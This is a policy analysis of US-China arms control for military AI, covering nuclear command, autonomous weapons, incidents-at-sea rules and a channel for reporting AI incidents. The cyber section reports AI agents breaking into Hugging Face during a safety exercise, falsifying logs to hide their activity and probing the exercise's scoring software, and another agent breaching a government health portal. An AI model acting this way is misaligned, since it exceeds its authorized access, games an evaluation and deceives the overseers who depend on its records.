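Experts also disagree about the pace. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were "racing" to put AI into conventional and nuclear command systems. In June, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) found that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it reported some progress in using AI to protect NC3 from hackers. A year earlier, Shanahan had seen no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but he thought AI was almost certain to spread to neighbouring systems.

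These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because AI systems the Pentagon is buying for intelligence and planning could affect a nuclear decision even if nobody classifies those systems as nuclear. Scharre and Depp's description of the United States is more specific than Kimball's and therefore more useful. Outsiders have too little evidence to judge the pace in China.

### Extending the pledge to warning and advice

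Several proposals would extend the Lima principle to the steps before the decision. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Next step | Attractiveness to both governments | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| Common definition of the human role | Moderate | Mostly through leaks or espionage |
| Exchanges about false alarms and testing | Moderate | A government stops attending; false answers are hard to spot |
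| Advance notice of missile launches | Fairly high | Satellites see an unannounced launch within minutes |
| Joint statement by the five recognized nuclear powers | High for the United States, uncertain for China | Hardly at all, though a refusal to sign would be public |
| Regular reports and independent audits | Low | A missing report is obvious; a false one may not be |

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. He would also forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes his proposal, which came out of a Track II dialogue, where non-official experts from the two countries meet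 and pass their results to their governments.

A useful definition must say what people do at each step. For example, the two governments could agree to require that a person check the original sensor data before a warning reaches a leader, and that two different kinds of sensor confirm the warning. They could also adopt a version of Shanahan's recommendation that American officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A government that followed these rules would protect its own leaders from a machine's mistakes, even if the other government ignored the rules.

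But the negotiators would first have to agree on what NC3 means. According to Su and colleagues, the term refers mainly to command-and-control software in China, while in the United States it covers a much wider range of infrastructure. A detailed definition would also require China to discuss a command system it has described only in general terms.

Exchanges on early warning could begin with past false alarms and methods of testing software. Neither side would have to reveal exactly what its sensors can see, information that would help an enemy deceive them. However, the United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a centre in Moscow where their officers would share warning data, and it never opened. Trump is also reluctant to share anything about AI. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

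Advance notice of missile launches is easier, since it reveals only that a launch is coming. China gave the United States some notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A standing arrangement would make a test less likely to set off a false alarm, whether a person or a machine was reading the sensors. It would not improve the advice leaders receive, but it is the only step in the table whose breach the other side could detect quickly and on its own.

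Four of the five recognized nuclear powers, the United States, China, Britain and France, have already endorsed human control over the decision to launch, so a joint statement by all five would mainly add Russia. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which would be a natural place to raise it. *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (Sinocism, 2026) lists the four points of their declaration, none of which mentions AI. Russia's earlier opposition is an obstacle, and Beijing may not want to press Moscow. A statement that only repeated the Lima wording would also not cover warning and advice.

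Kimball goes further, proposing regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations, independent audits of their safeguards, and automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Governments could install firebreaks on their own, but audits of them would meet the same resistance as any other inspection of nuclear command.

He also proposes that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation, so that leaders don't have to respond within minutes. With several hours, a president could ask which parts of a warning came from AI and have people check them. The United States would have to accept that an attack might destroy its land-based missiles before the president decided, and rely on its submarines to retaliate. China would have to trust that enough of its smaller force would survive, which becomes harder if American AI gets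 better at finding it.

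## Autonomous weapons: rules about behaviour instead of limits on machines

A president may never have to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but an army in a conventional war may choose thousands of targets a day. The American and Chinese militaries are both interested in letting machines choose some of them. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A drone whose pilot picks every target by remote control is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

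### The declarations they declined

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, where the United States and China both endorsed a short, non-binding call to action. The United States also launched its own Political Declaration there, which asks governments to test military AI for clearly defined uses, train the people who operate it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Sixty countries have endorsed the declaration, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), but China has not.

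Tong Zhao's explanation that Beijing distrusts the word "responsible" is incomplete, because China endorsed the call to action, which also used the word. China may have objected more to joining a text that Washington had written and would take credit for.

At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries signed a "Blueprint for Action". The United States signed but China abstained, as Hiebert recounts in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its declaration, and the United States and China both declined, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

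The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the Spanish summit doesn't explain the refusal. Its delegate, Li Chijiang, urged countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and keep weapons under human control. He also said China would continue building AI into its forces but would not enter an arms race.

In the view of Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, China found the principles vague and thought they favoured countries already ahead, while it needed room to catch up. He thinks the United States wanted to protect its lead and preferred to write rules with its allies. The nearest thing to an official American explanation is a January 2026 memo by Pete Hegseth, quoted by Hiebert, which called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. However, the memo came before the summit and concerned Pentagon policy.

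Jin also names two obstacles both governments face: rules on military AI are very hard to verify, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can write rules for it.

These are serious problems for a treaty, but they don't explain this refusal well. The declaration was voluntary, and China endorsed an earlier text in 2023 and the United States another in 2024, although nobody could have verified compliance with those either. Jin argues that Washington feared binding rules, but also says that both governments saw little value in the declaration because it wasn't binding. The change of administration is a simpler explanation for the American refusal.

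### What each government means by human control

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that leave room for "appropriate" human judgement. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before deployment. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, such as supervised guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles.

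China set out a much narrower category in a 2022 paper for the UN talks. It wanted to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, to which it gave five characteristics:

- They carry enough force to kill.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn by themselves and develop abilities beyond what people expected.

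If a weapon must meet all five criteria to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time and their use follows the laws of war.

Take a drone built to attack landing ships. An officer marks a box of sea 20 kilometres on each side, loads images of the enemy's landing ships, and launches the drone to search for two hours. The engineers could build three versions:

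| Version | Under the American directive | Under the Chinese paper |
|---|---|---|
| The officer approves each target | Semi-autonomous, allowed | Under human control, allowed |
| The drone picks its target, but the officer can call it off | Autonomous, allowed after senior review | "Acceptable", because a person can suspend it |
| The drone picks its target and has no radio link after launch | Autonomous, can still pass senior review | Unclear: nobody can suspend it, but it doesn't kill regardless of target |

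American officials could say the officer exercised human judgement over the middle version by choosing the box and the type of ship. Chinese officials could say people control it because they can call it off. Both would be describing their own policy accurately, although neither policy requires a person to approve the strike. They might disagree about the third version, since an American review could accept a drone that China's "acceptable" category seems to exclude.

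An officer who supervises forty of these drones may have little control over them, even with the ability to call off an attack. In his contribution to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao writes that in many systems nominally under human control, the human's role shrinks to "formal approval or symbolic oversight".

Many supporters of a treaty therefore ask for "meaningful human control". They disagree about the details but generally want the operator to understand how the weapon will behave, know what is near the target, and have time to intervene. The middle version might meet that standard with one drone per officer and fail it with forty, even though the drone would be the same.

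The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's security centre have tried to bring such differences into the open. They have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and in Munich in February 2024 they discussed the first six entries of a shared glossary. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, these entries include "lethality", "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". The two teams compared the definitions that agencies of each government had published, and didn't try to write common ones.

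This is more useful than a compromise definition, which could have hidden the disagreement. The dialogue has also produced compromises, such as the participants' agreement that AI weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". That phrase would fit every version of the drone except perhaps the last. A glossary of published terms also can't show what orders a PLA drone unit receives.

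### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In October 2026 a UN General Assembly committee voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, and China abstained.

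The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November for the review conference they hold every five years. A group of government experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible text, but not on whether it should be binding. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to the role of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Campaigners wanted one year of negotiations on binding rules, while the United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding text.

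The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise under which the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they may recommend making it a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn, who heads a legal advocacy group, described it as "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

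The best case for binding rules now is that armies will find these weapons harder to give up once they depend on them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, calls for a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. If consensus fails again, supporters could negotiate through the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Governments bypassed the convention in a similar way when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of that treaty, and if they also refused one on autonomous weapons, it would not legally bind the American or Chinese military.

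China has more flexibility than the United States, which opposes binding rules outright. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that Beijing maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Its narrow definition of autonomous weapons would let it support a ban without giving up much. Meanwhile, Hiebert reports that Georgetown University researchers who studied thousands of PLA procurement requests found prototypes of AI that can pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and find and strike targets. That work follows Xi's 2022 call for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces", which Yuan (2026) notes in *China and AI-Military Integration*.

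Outsiders disagree about whether anyone has used these weapons yet. Activists told the Los Angeles Times that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts. Experts told the German news agency DPA there was no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Both groups may be talking about the same drones, because a video of an attack doesn't show whether an operator approved it.

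### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

A rule that a drone must keep a certain distance from a warship avoids this problem, because the warship's crew can measure the distance. The United States and the Soviet Union used rules of this kind for their crewed ships and aircraft. Through the 1960s the two navies shadowed and crowded each other, and pilots flew mock attacks on ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan.

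The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It didn't limit the number or type of ships, and its main rules concerned conduct:

- Ships had to stay clear enough of each other to avoid a collision. A ship that shadowed another could not hinder or endanger it.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
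- Pilots had to approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution, and could not fly mock attacks or perform stunts over ships.
- Ships within sight of each other had to signal their manoeuvres with flags, lights or sounds from the international codes. The navies later added a table of special signals for messages those codes didn't cover.
- Each side had to broadcast a warning of dangerous activities at sea, normally three to five days ahead.

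The navies reported collisions and other incidents to each other through their attachés. Delegations met once a year to review what had gone wrong, and they continued to meet after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts stopped. The agreement was binding but needed no inspectors, because each captain could see what the other ship did.

The agreement's record is fairly good. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations between the two countries had been poor for several years by then, so a friendlier political climate can't fully explain the improvement. Horowitz is more cautious, saying the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

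The agreement also had gaps. The two sides never agreed on a fixed minimum distance, and the rules applied on the high seas but not in coastal waters. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters where Moscow denied their right to sail. Any similar agreement for the South China Sea would have to address China's claims to much of it, perhaps by applying the rules everywhere without settling whose waters they are.

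The United States and China have had non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014. But these rules were written for crews, and they don't cover how an uncrewed vessel should answer a call from a worried captain. International maritime law also defines a warship partly by its crew.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Governments would share information about AI-enabled military systems, especially those they deploy, and would notify each other of accidents. He notes that when software causes an accident, it is difficult to convince a rival that nobody ordered it. A government that had already explained what its vessels do after a fault would have a better chance of being believed. But the same information could reveal what the vessels can do, or help a rival fix its own vessels. Horowitz thinks methods that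 improve safety without improving performance would be easiest to share, but admits it is unclear how this would work technically.

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, suggests more specific steps in his reply to Sisson. He proposes that the two militaries give notice of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems, and agree on how to communicate when such a system does something unintended. He would also require a person to authorize any use of weapons in routine encounters.

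### An encounter in the South China Sea

In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines while the ship operating it was nearby. The Pentagon said the crew ignored the American ship's radio calls. China said it had picked up an unidentified object to protect shipping, and returned the drone five days later. Nobody was hurt, and the drone was unarmed and slow.

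A faster vessel could give a captain much less time to react. Suppose an American uncrewed patrol vessel is following a Chinese destroyer when a fishing boat crosses its path. The software turns the patrol vessel sharply to avoid a collision, leaving it headed straight for the destroyer, two nautical miles away. Each is moving towards the other at 20 knots, so they will meet in three minutes.

Without rules, the Chinese captain calls by radio and gets no answer, because the American operator is busy with six other vessels. A container on the American vessel's deck could hold cameras or missiles. The captain knows Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with uncrewed boats full of explosives. With one minute left, he opens fire. Washington says China destroyed a vessel that was avoiding a fishing boat, while Beijing says its crew stopped an attack.

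Now suppose the two navies have combined the 1972 duties with some of Kahl's ideas and set a minimum distance of one nautical mile:

1. The vessel has been broadcasting a code that identifies it as American and uncrewed. When it turns, it automatically signals that it is avoiding another boat.
2. The captain calls on an agreed frequency, which an American duty officer must answer within 60 seconds. By then the vessel is about 1.3 miles away.
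3. The officer turns it away. If nobody answers, the software has to turn it away by itself before it reaches the one-mile limit, which leaves about 30 seconds.
4. If the vessel crosses the limit anyway, the captain has 90 seconds left and clear evidence that something is wrong.
5. Both navies keep their radar records and compare them at the annual review.

A hostile vessel could send the same friendly signals, so the captain shouldn't rely on them. He can rely more on the vessel's turn, which he can track on his own radar. Radar shows the turn whether an operator, a program or a fault is steering, without revealing the software that an inspector would have to examine. China would already have the American vessel's track, so comparing records afterwards would reveal few American secrets.

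Kahl himself points out that observers can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. His proposed rule on authorizing weapons is also hard to verify. The Chinese captain could see the vessel fire, but not whether an American had approved the shot.

### Where rules of conduct break down

Swarms would make accidental breaches much more common. If a vessel had a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of crossing the limit by mistake on any day, a navy that met one such vessel a day would see a breach about every three years, while a navy that met 200 a day would see one about every five days. Captains might start to ignore breaches, or conclude that the other side was using "accidents" to test them. Two hundred vessels could also surround a destroyer even if each stayed outside the limit. The rules would therefore need to cover the group as a whole, as the 1972 agreement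 did by barring ships from hindering a formation.

Jamming could stop the American officer from turning the vessel away, and false satellite signals could make its software place it two miles from the destroyer when it was half a mile away. The Chinese captain would see a breach without knowing the cause, and his own side might have done the jamming. A rule that vessels must stop when they lose contact would make them safer, but an enemy could then stop them by jamming. In 2016 a Chinese crew needed only a small boat to take the American drone.

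In wartime, neither navy would keep broadcasting its vessels' positions, because each would want them to approach without warning. Horowitz expects an incidents agreement to work best in peacetime, partly because nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. The hours before a war could be especially dangerous. A navy planning a surprise attack could send patrol vessels that followed the rules for months, until captains on the other side stopped worrying about them, and then send one full of explosives. At the speeds in the example, a one-mile limit would give the captain 90 seconds to react. A five-mile limit would give him seven and a half minutes, but both navies might reject it because their patrol vessels could observe much less from that distance.

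## Cyberattacks by AI agents, and the channel for reporting incidents

Engineers who find an intruder in a power company's network may not know which country it came from, whereas the captain of a destroyer can see whose vessel is approaching. Even if the engineers traced the attack to an American laboratory, they couldn't tell whether anyone in Washington had ordered it. Until recently they could assume that a person had ordered it. But an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself on a computer or over the internet, can now break into a foreign system without orders.

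### What the break-ins of 2026 showed about blame

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). VOA reports that nearly 700 agents broke in during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing.

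The developer took a week after the attack ended to recognize its own agents. Suppose the victim had been a Chinese company, and Chinese officials had asked the US government about the attack on 15 July. American officials would have checked with their military and intelligence agencies and truthfully answered that they knew of no American operation. Five days later they would have learned that American software was responsible, and Chinese officials would have had to decide whether the first answer was a lie.

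The motive would also have been hard to guess. METR, a research organization that examined the attack, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the exercise's scoring software operated. No government has attacked a foreign company for that reason, so Chinese analysts would probably have looked for a more familiar motive.

Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither break-in caused an international crisis, but one victim was American and the other was an American ally. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

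Rival states have hacked each other for decades with little serious escalation. An analysis in Just Security, an American journal on law and security, attributes this partly to the people in charge, who calibrated each operation carefully. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions removes that safeguard. The analysis describes accidental nuclear escalation as unlikely but serious enough to prepare for.

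### What Sisson and Jiang would forbid

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University each proposed rules for such cases in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in the Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, which had met 14 times by June, according to Xiao and colleagues.

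Sisson proposes that only people be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. As The Straits Times summarizes her reasoning, an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack had been ordered. Jiang proposes nearly the same ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and protection for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare.

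Neither proposal would stop a general from ordering an attack on nuclear command. Kühn and Williams go further and suggest discouraging all cyberattacks on nuclear command early in a crisis. Of the two proposals, Jiang's is more specific about civilian targets. Under the other, an official could argue that a provincial hospital isn't "strategically important". Both armed forces would give up much more if Jiang's protection also ruled out attacks that people order. A UN group of experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed in 2015 that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through unlawful cyber operations. Accidental damage wouldn't breach that norm.

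Under Sisson's rule, the United States would mainly give up speed. Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations* quotes Trump's cyber strategy of March 2026, which promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defending networks and for disruption. According to Just Security, press reports in June suggested that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model in offensive operations. These operations could continue under the rule, but an agent that found a way into a Chinese power grid while pursuing hackers would have to stop and wait for a person.

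Washington is also increasing the number of people who might cause an accident. A presidential memorandum orders a programme in which approved private companies, under federal control, would carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. If one of those companies' agents damaged a Chinese network by mistake, Beijing might well refuse to believe that the US government was not involved.

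China would have to restrict operations that it doesn't admit to. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about thirty organizations, with people stepping in at only a few decisions. American agencies also say, and Beijing denies, that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon have hidden in American energy, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt them in a war.

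Sisson's rule would therefore need to define when an attack starts. Hackers who plan to cut off a city's electricity may first spend a year inside the power company's network. Governments usually treat that intrusion as espionage, which Sisson's rule does not cover. If the attack starts only when the power is cut, an AI agent could do everything up to that point without an officer's approval. If it starts with the break-in, an officer could approve a campaign once and leave an agent to run it for months.

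The victim couldn't check any of this, because an attack looks the same whether an officer or a program started it. Like the Lima statement, the rule would depend on each government's wish to keep such decisions away from software. That wish is probably strong in peacetime, but it would be weaker in a war that the side with faster agents was winning.

Jiang's hotline addresses a different danger. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what happened. Even a prompt phone call takes minutes, by which time two programs could have attacked each other many times. The hotline would therefore work better with a rule that defensive software may block intruders on its own network but needs a person's permission to attack a foreign one.

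### How a warning would travel

The September summit produced a promise to set up an incident channel but no procedure for using it. Officials hoped to have a basic crisis framework by the Shenzhen summit and settle the details afterwards, according to an October South China Morning Post report relayed by 최 in *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*. They were also considering a permanent body with members from research institutes and industry. In Shenzhen the two sides pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese summary quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The next day Trump promised "joint guardrails" but gave no details about their content, timing or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

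A government can't report an incident it hasn't heard about, so a warning would have to start with a company. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules are poorly suited to this. A California law in force since January 2026 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which it defines mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. China's deadlines are much shorter, some of them an hour, but they apply to companies that suffer an incident on their own networks. A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's network could fall outside both sets of rules.

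The two governments would then need a threshold for reporting incidents to each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The table applies their descriptions to four invented incidents.

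| Incident | Triolo's trigger | Chan's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a Chinese company's website and changes nothing | Warning | No warning |
| An agent copies patient records | Warning | Depends on how the governments measure harm |
| An agent shuts down a hospital | Warning | Warning |
| An agent enters a nuclear command network and changes nothing | Warning | Unclear, since it has done no damage yet |

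Triolo's trigger would produce many more warnings, most of them trivial. It would also give the staff regular practice, and the other side might hear about an agent before it did any damage. With Chan's threshold, the first message might arrive after a hospital had already lost power. The last row needs its own rule whichever approach the governments choose. Sisson says that when an incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure, the communication should quickly reach both leaders.

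She also distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government that has ordered an attack won't report it, so the victim would have to send the first message. The channel must therefore carry questions as well as warnings, and the governments would have to agree on how quickly to answer questions.

It is also unclear which side should report some incidents. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But anyone can download some of the best Chinese models and run them anywhere. If criminals in a third country used one to attack an American bank, Beijing might know less about the attack than the bank did. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China also judges AI risks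 by what they could do to the Communist Party's hold on power. Beijing might therefore want to count a chatbot that spreads banned political material as an incident, which Washington would be very unlikely to accept.

Nobody has said publicly who would report an incident through the channel. Triolo suggests technical staff at the countries' AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Jiang's hotline would connect the two militaries, while trade negotiators run the dialogue that produced the channel. Within China's Foreign Ministry, the arms-control department is formally responsible for AI. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility. An engineer can explain what an agent did but can't assure the other government that the president didn't order it. The simplest arrangement may be a single office on each side, open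 at all hours, that takes every message and passes it to whoever can answer.

Jiang would let the calling government say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. In a case like Hugging Face, "still under investigation" would have been the only honest answer for a week. A warning would be more useful if it also included facts the victim could check, such as the internet addresses the agents were using and when the company would shut them down. If the activity stopped then, the victim would know that the caller controlled the agents. It still wouldn't know whether the caller had sent them, although an attacker would have to give up its operation to make a false denial convincing.

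How the other side should respond is also undecided. It could isolate the affected computers, send its records to help the company find the fault, and refrain from retaliating during the investigation. Neither government is likely to promise to wait while its hospitals are closed, but they might agree to a short pause before retaliation, perhaps a few hours, provided the attack had stopped.

The specialists don't expect much more than this. Chris McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear, though he says dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Sisson expected no major breakthrough in November and said that even a modest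 agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Most of the procedure for a reporting channel, itself a modest goal, is still missing.

### Unanswered calls and doubtful answers

The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but the record of crisis calls is poor. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China's defence ministry later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere.

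Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that the military line is useful because, in her account, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Junior officers have no authority to improvise. A fast phone line can't shorten this delay, which comes after the call is received.

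The closest parallel to an AI accident may be the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people. The United States said its planners had used faulty maps and mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav military office. President Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, who did not take the call for about a week. When Washington gave its full explanation the next month, Beijing rejected it, and many Chinese still believe the attack was deliberate.

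Calls have also succeeded. In October 2020 and January 2021, after American intelligence suggested that the Chinese were worried about an attack, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not planning one. Li took both calls. They were arranged in advance and took place during a period of tension, but neither followed a bombing or a shootdown, so Li didn't have to defend his government's conduct or wait for it to decide how to respond.

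This suggests that warnings will work better than questions. If an American company's agents were loose in a Chinese network, Washington could send a written message with the addresses and times, and Chinese engineers could use it even if no official replied. If Washington wanted to know whether China was behind a break-in at an American power company, it would have to wait for the process that Freeman describes. The two governments could reduce the problem by authorizing duty officers to confirm that a message had arrived and to pass on technical facts, and leaving any statement about responsibility to their superiors. At the September summit they agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

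An answer can also be false, and a victim who knows that part of it is false may reject the part that is true. In 2023 Beijing said that its balloon was a civilian weather craft that the wind had blown off course. American officials never accepted that it was civilian, but some later thought that wind might have pushed it off its intended route.

An explanation is more believable if the government giving it rarely lies. Suppose Beijing thinks a break-in is equally likely to be an accident or an attack (these figures are invented). If it was an accident, there is a 90 percent chance that Washington will say so. If it was an attack, there is a 60 percent chance that Washington will claim it was an accident. Hearing "it was an accident" should then raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to 60 percent. If attackers would make the false claim just 10 percent of the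 time, the estimate should rise to 90 percent. The channel is therefore most useful to governments that don't lie on it, which gives each government some reason to be honest, at least about small incidents. Technical detail also makes an explanation more believable, because a false story has to match records that the victim already holds.

If the two governments got into the habit of reporting accidents, the victim of an unreported break-in would have more reason to suspect an attack. That suspicion could easily be wrong, because the other government might not have heard from the company responsible yet.

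An honest warning can also give away secrets. To explain how its agents got into a Chinese network, an American company might have to describe a flaw in software that American firms also use. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws they find in their own products to the government within 48 hours, and American officials suspect that some of those reports reach the state's hackers. A Chinese warning would show American officials what a Chinese model could do and how well its developer controlled it. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

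The governments could solve part of this problem by delaying some details. A first message needs only addresses, times and affected systems. Details of the flaw could follow once the manufacturer had issued a fix, when they would be much less useful to an attacker. But the delay wouldn't hide the victim's weaknesses, because a government that confirmed an accidental attack had shut down its hospitals would show a rival how to shut them down deliberately.

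### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The two countries have made an unsigned promise about hacking once before. On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, although Chinese hackers were the main suspects in that year's theft of records on some 21.5 million people from the American government's personnel office.

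The agreement also created a channel for requests for help with cybercrime. Each side promised to answer the other's requests, ministers would meet twice a year to review the answers, and a hotline would handle problems that arose in answering them. The ministers' meetings ended after October 2017.

Chinese break-ins did decline. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served its government, and reported in June 2016 that their successful intrusions had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, with the first attempt coming the next day.

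One explanation for the fall is American pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with stealing trade secrets, and in August 2015 the press reported that Obama was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from theft. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington within weeks, and the pledge followed. Another explanation is that Xi was reorganizing the PLA and cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit, which he might have done without that pressure. Part of the fall also may not have been real. China seems to have moved much of this work from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to detect, and FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw.

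Pressure and reorganization explain the timing better than the pledge alone does. But the pledge may have helped the lower level last, since it gave Xi a public reason to discipline his own officers.

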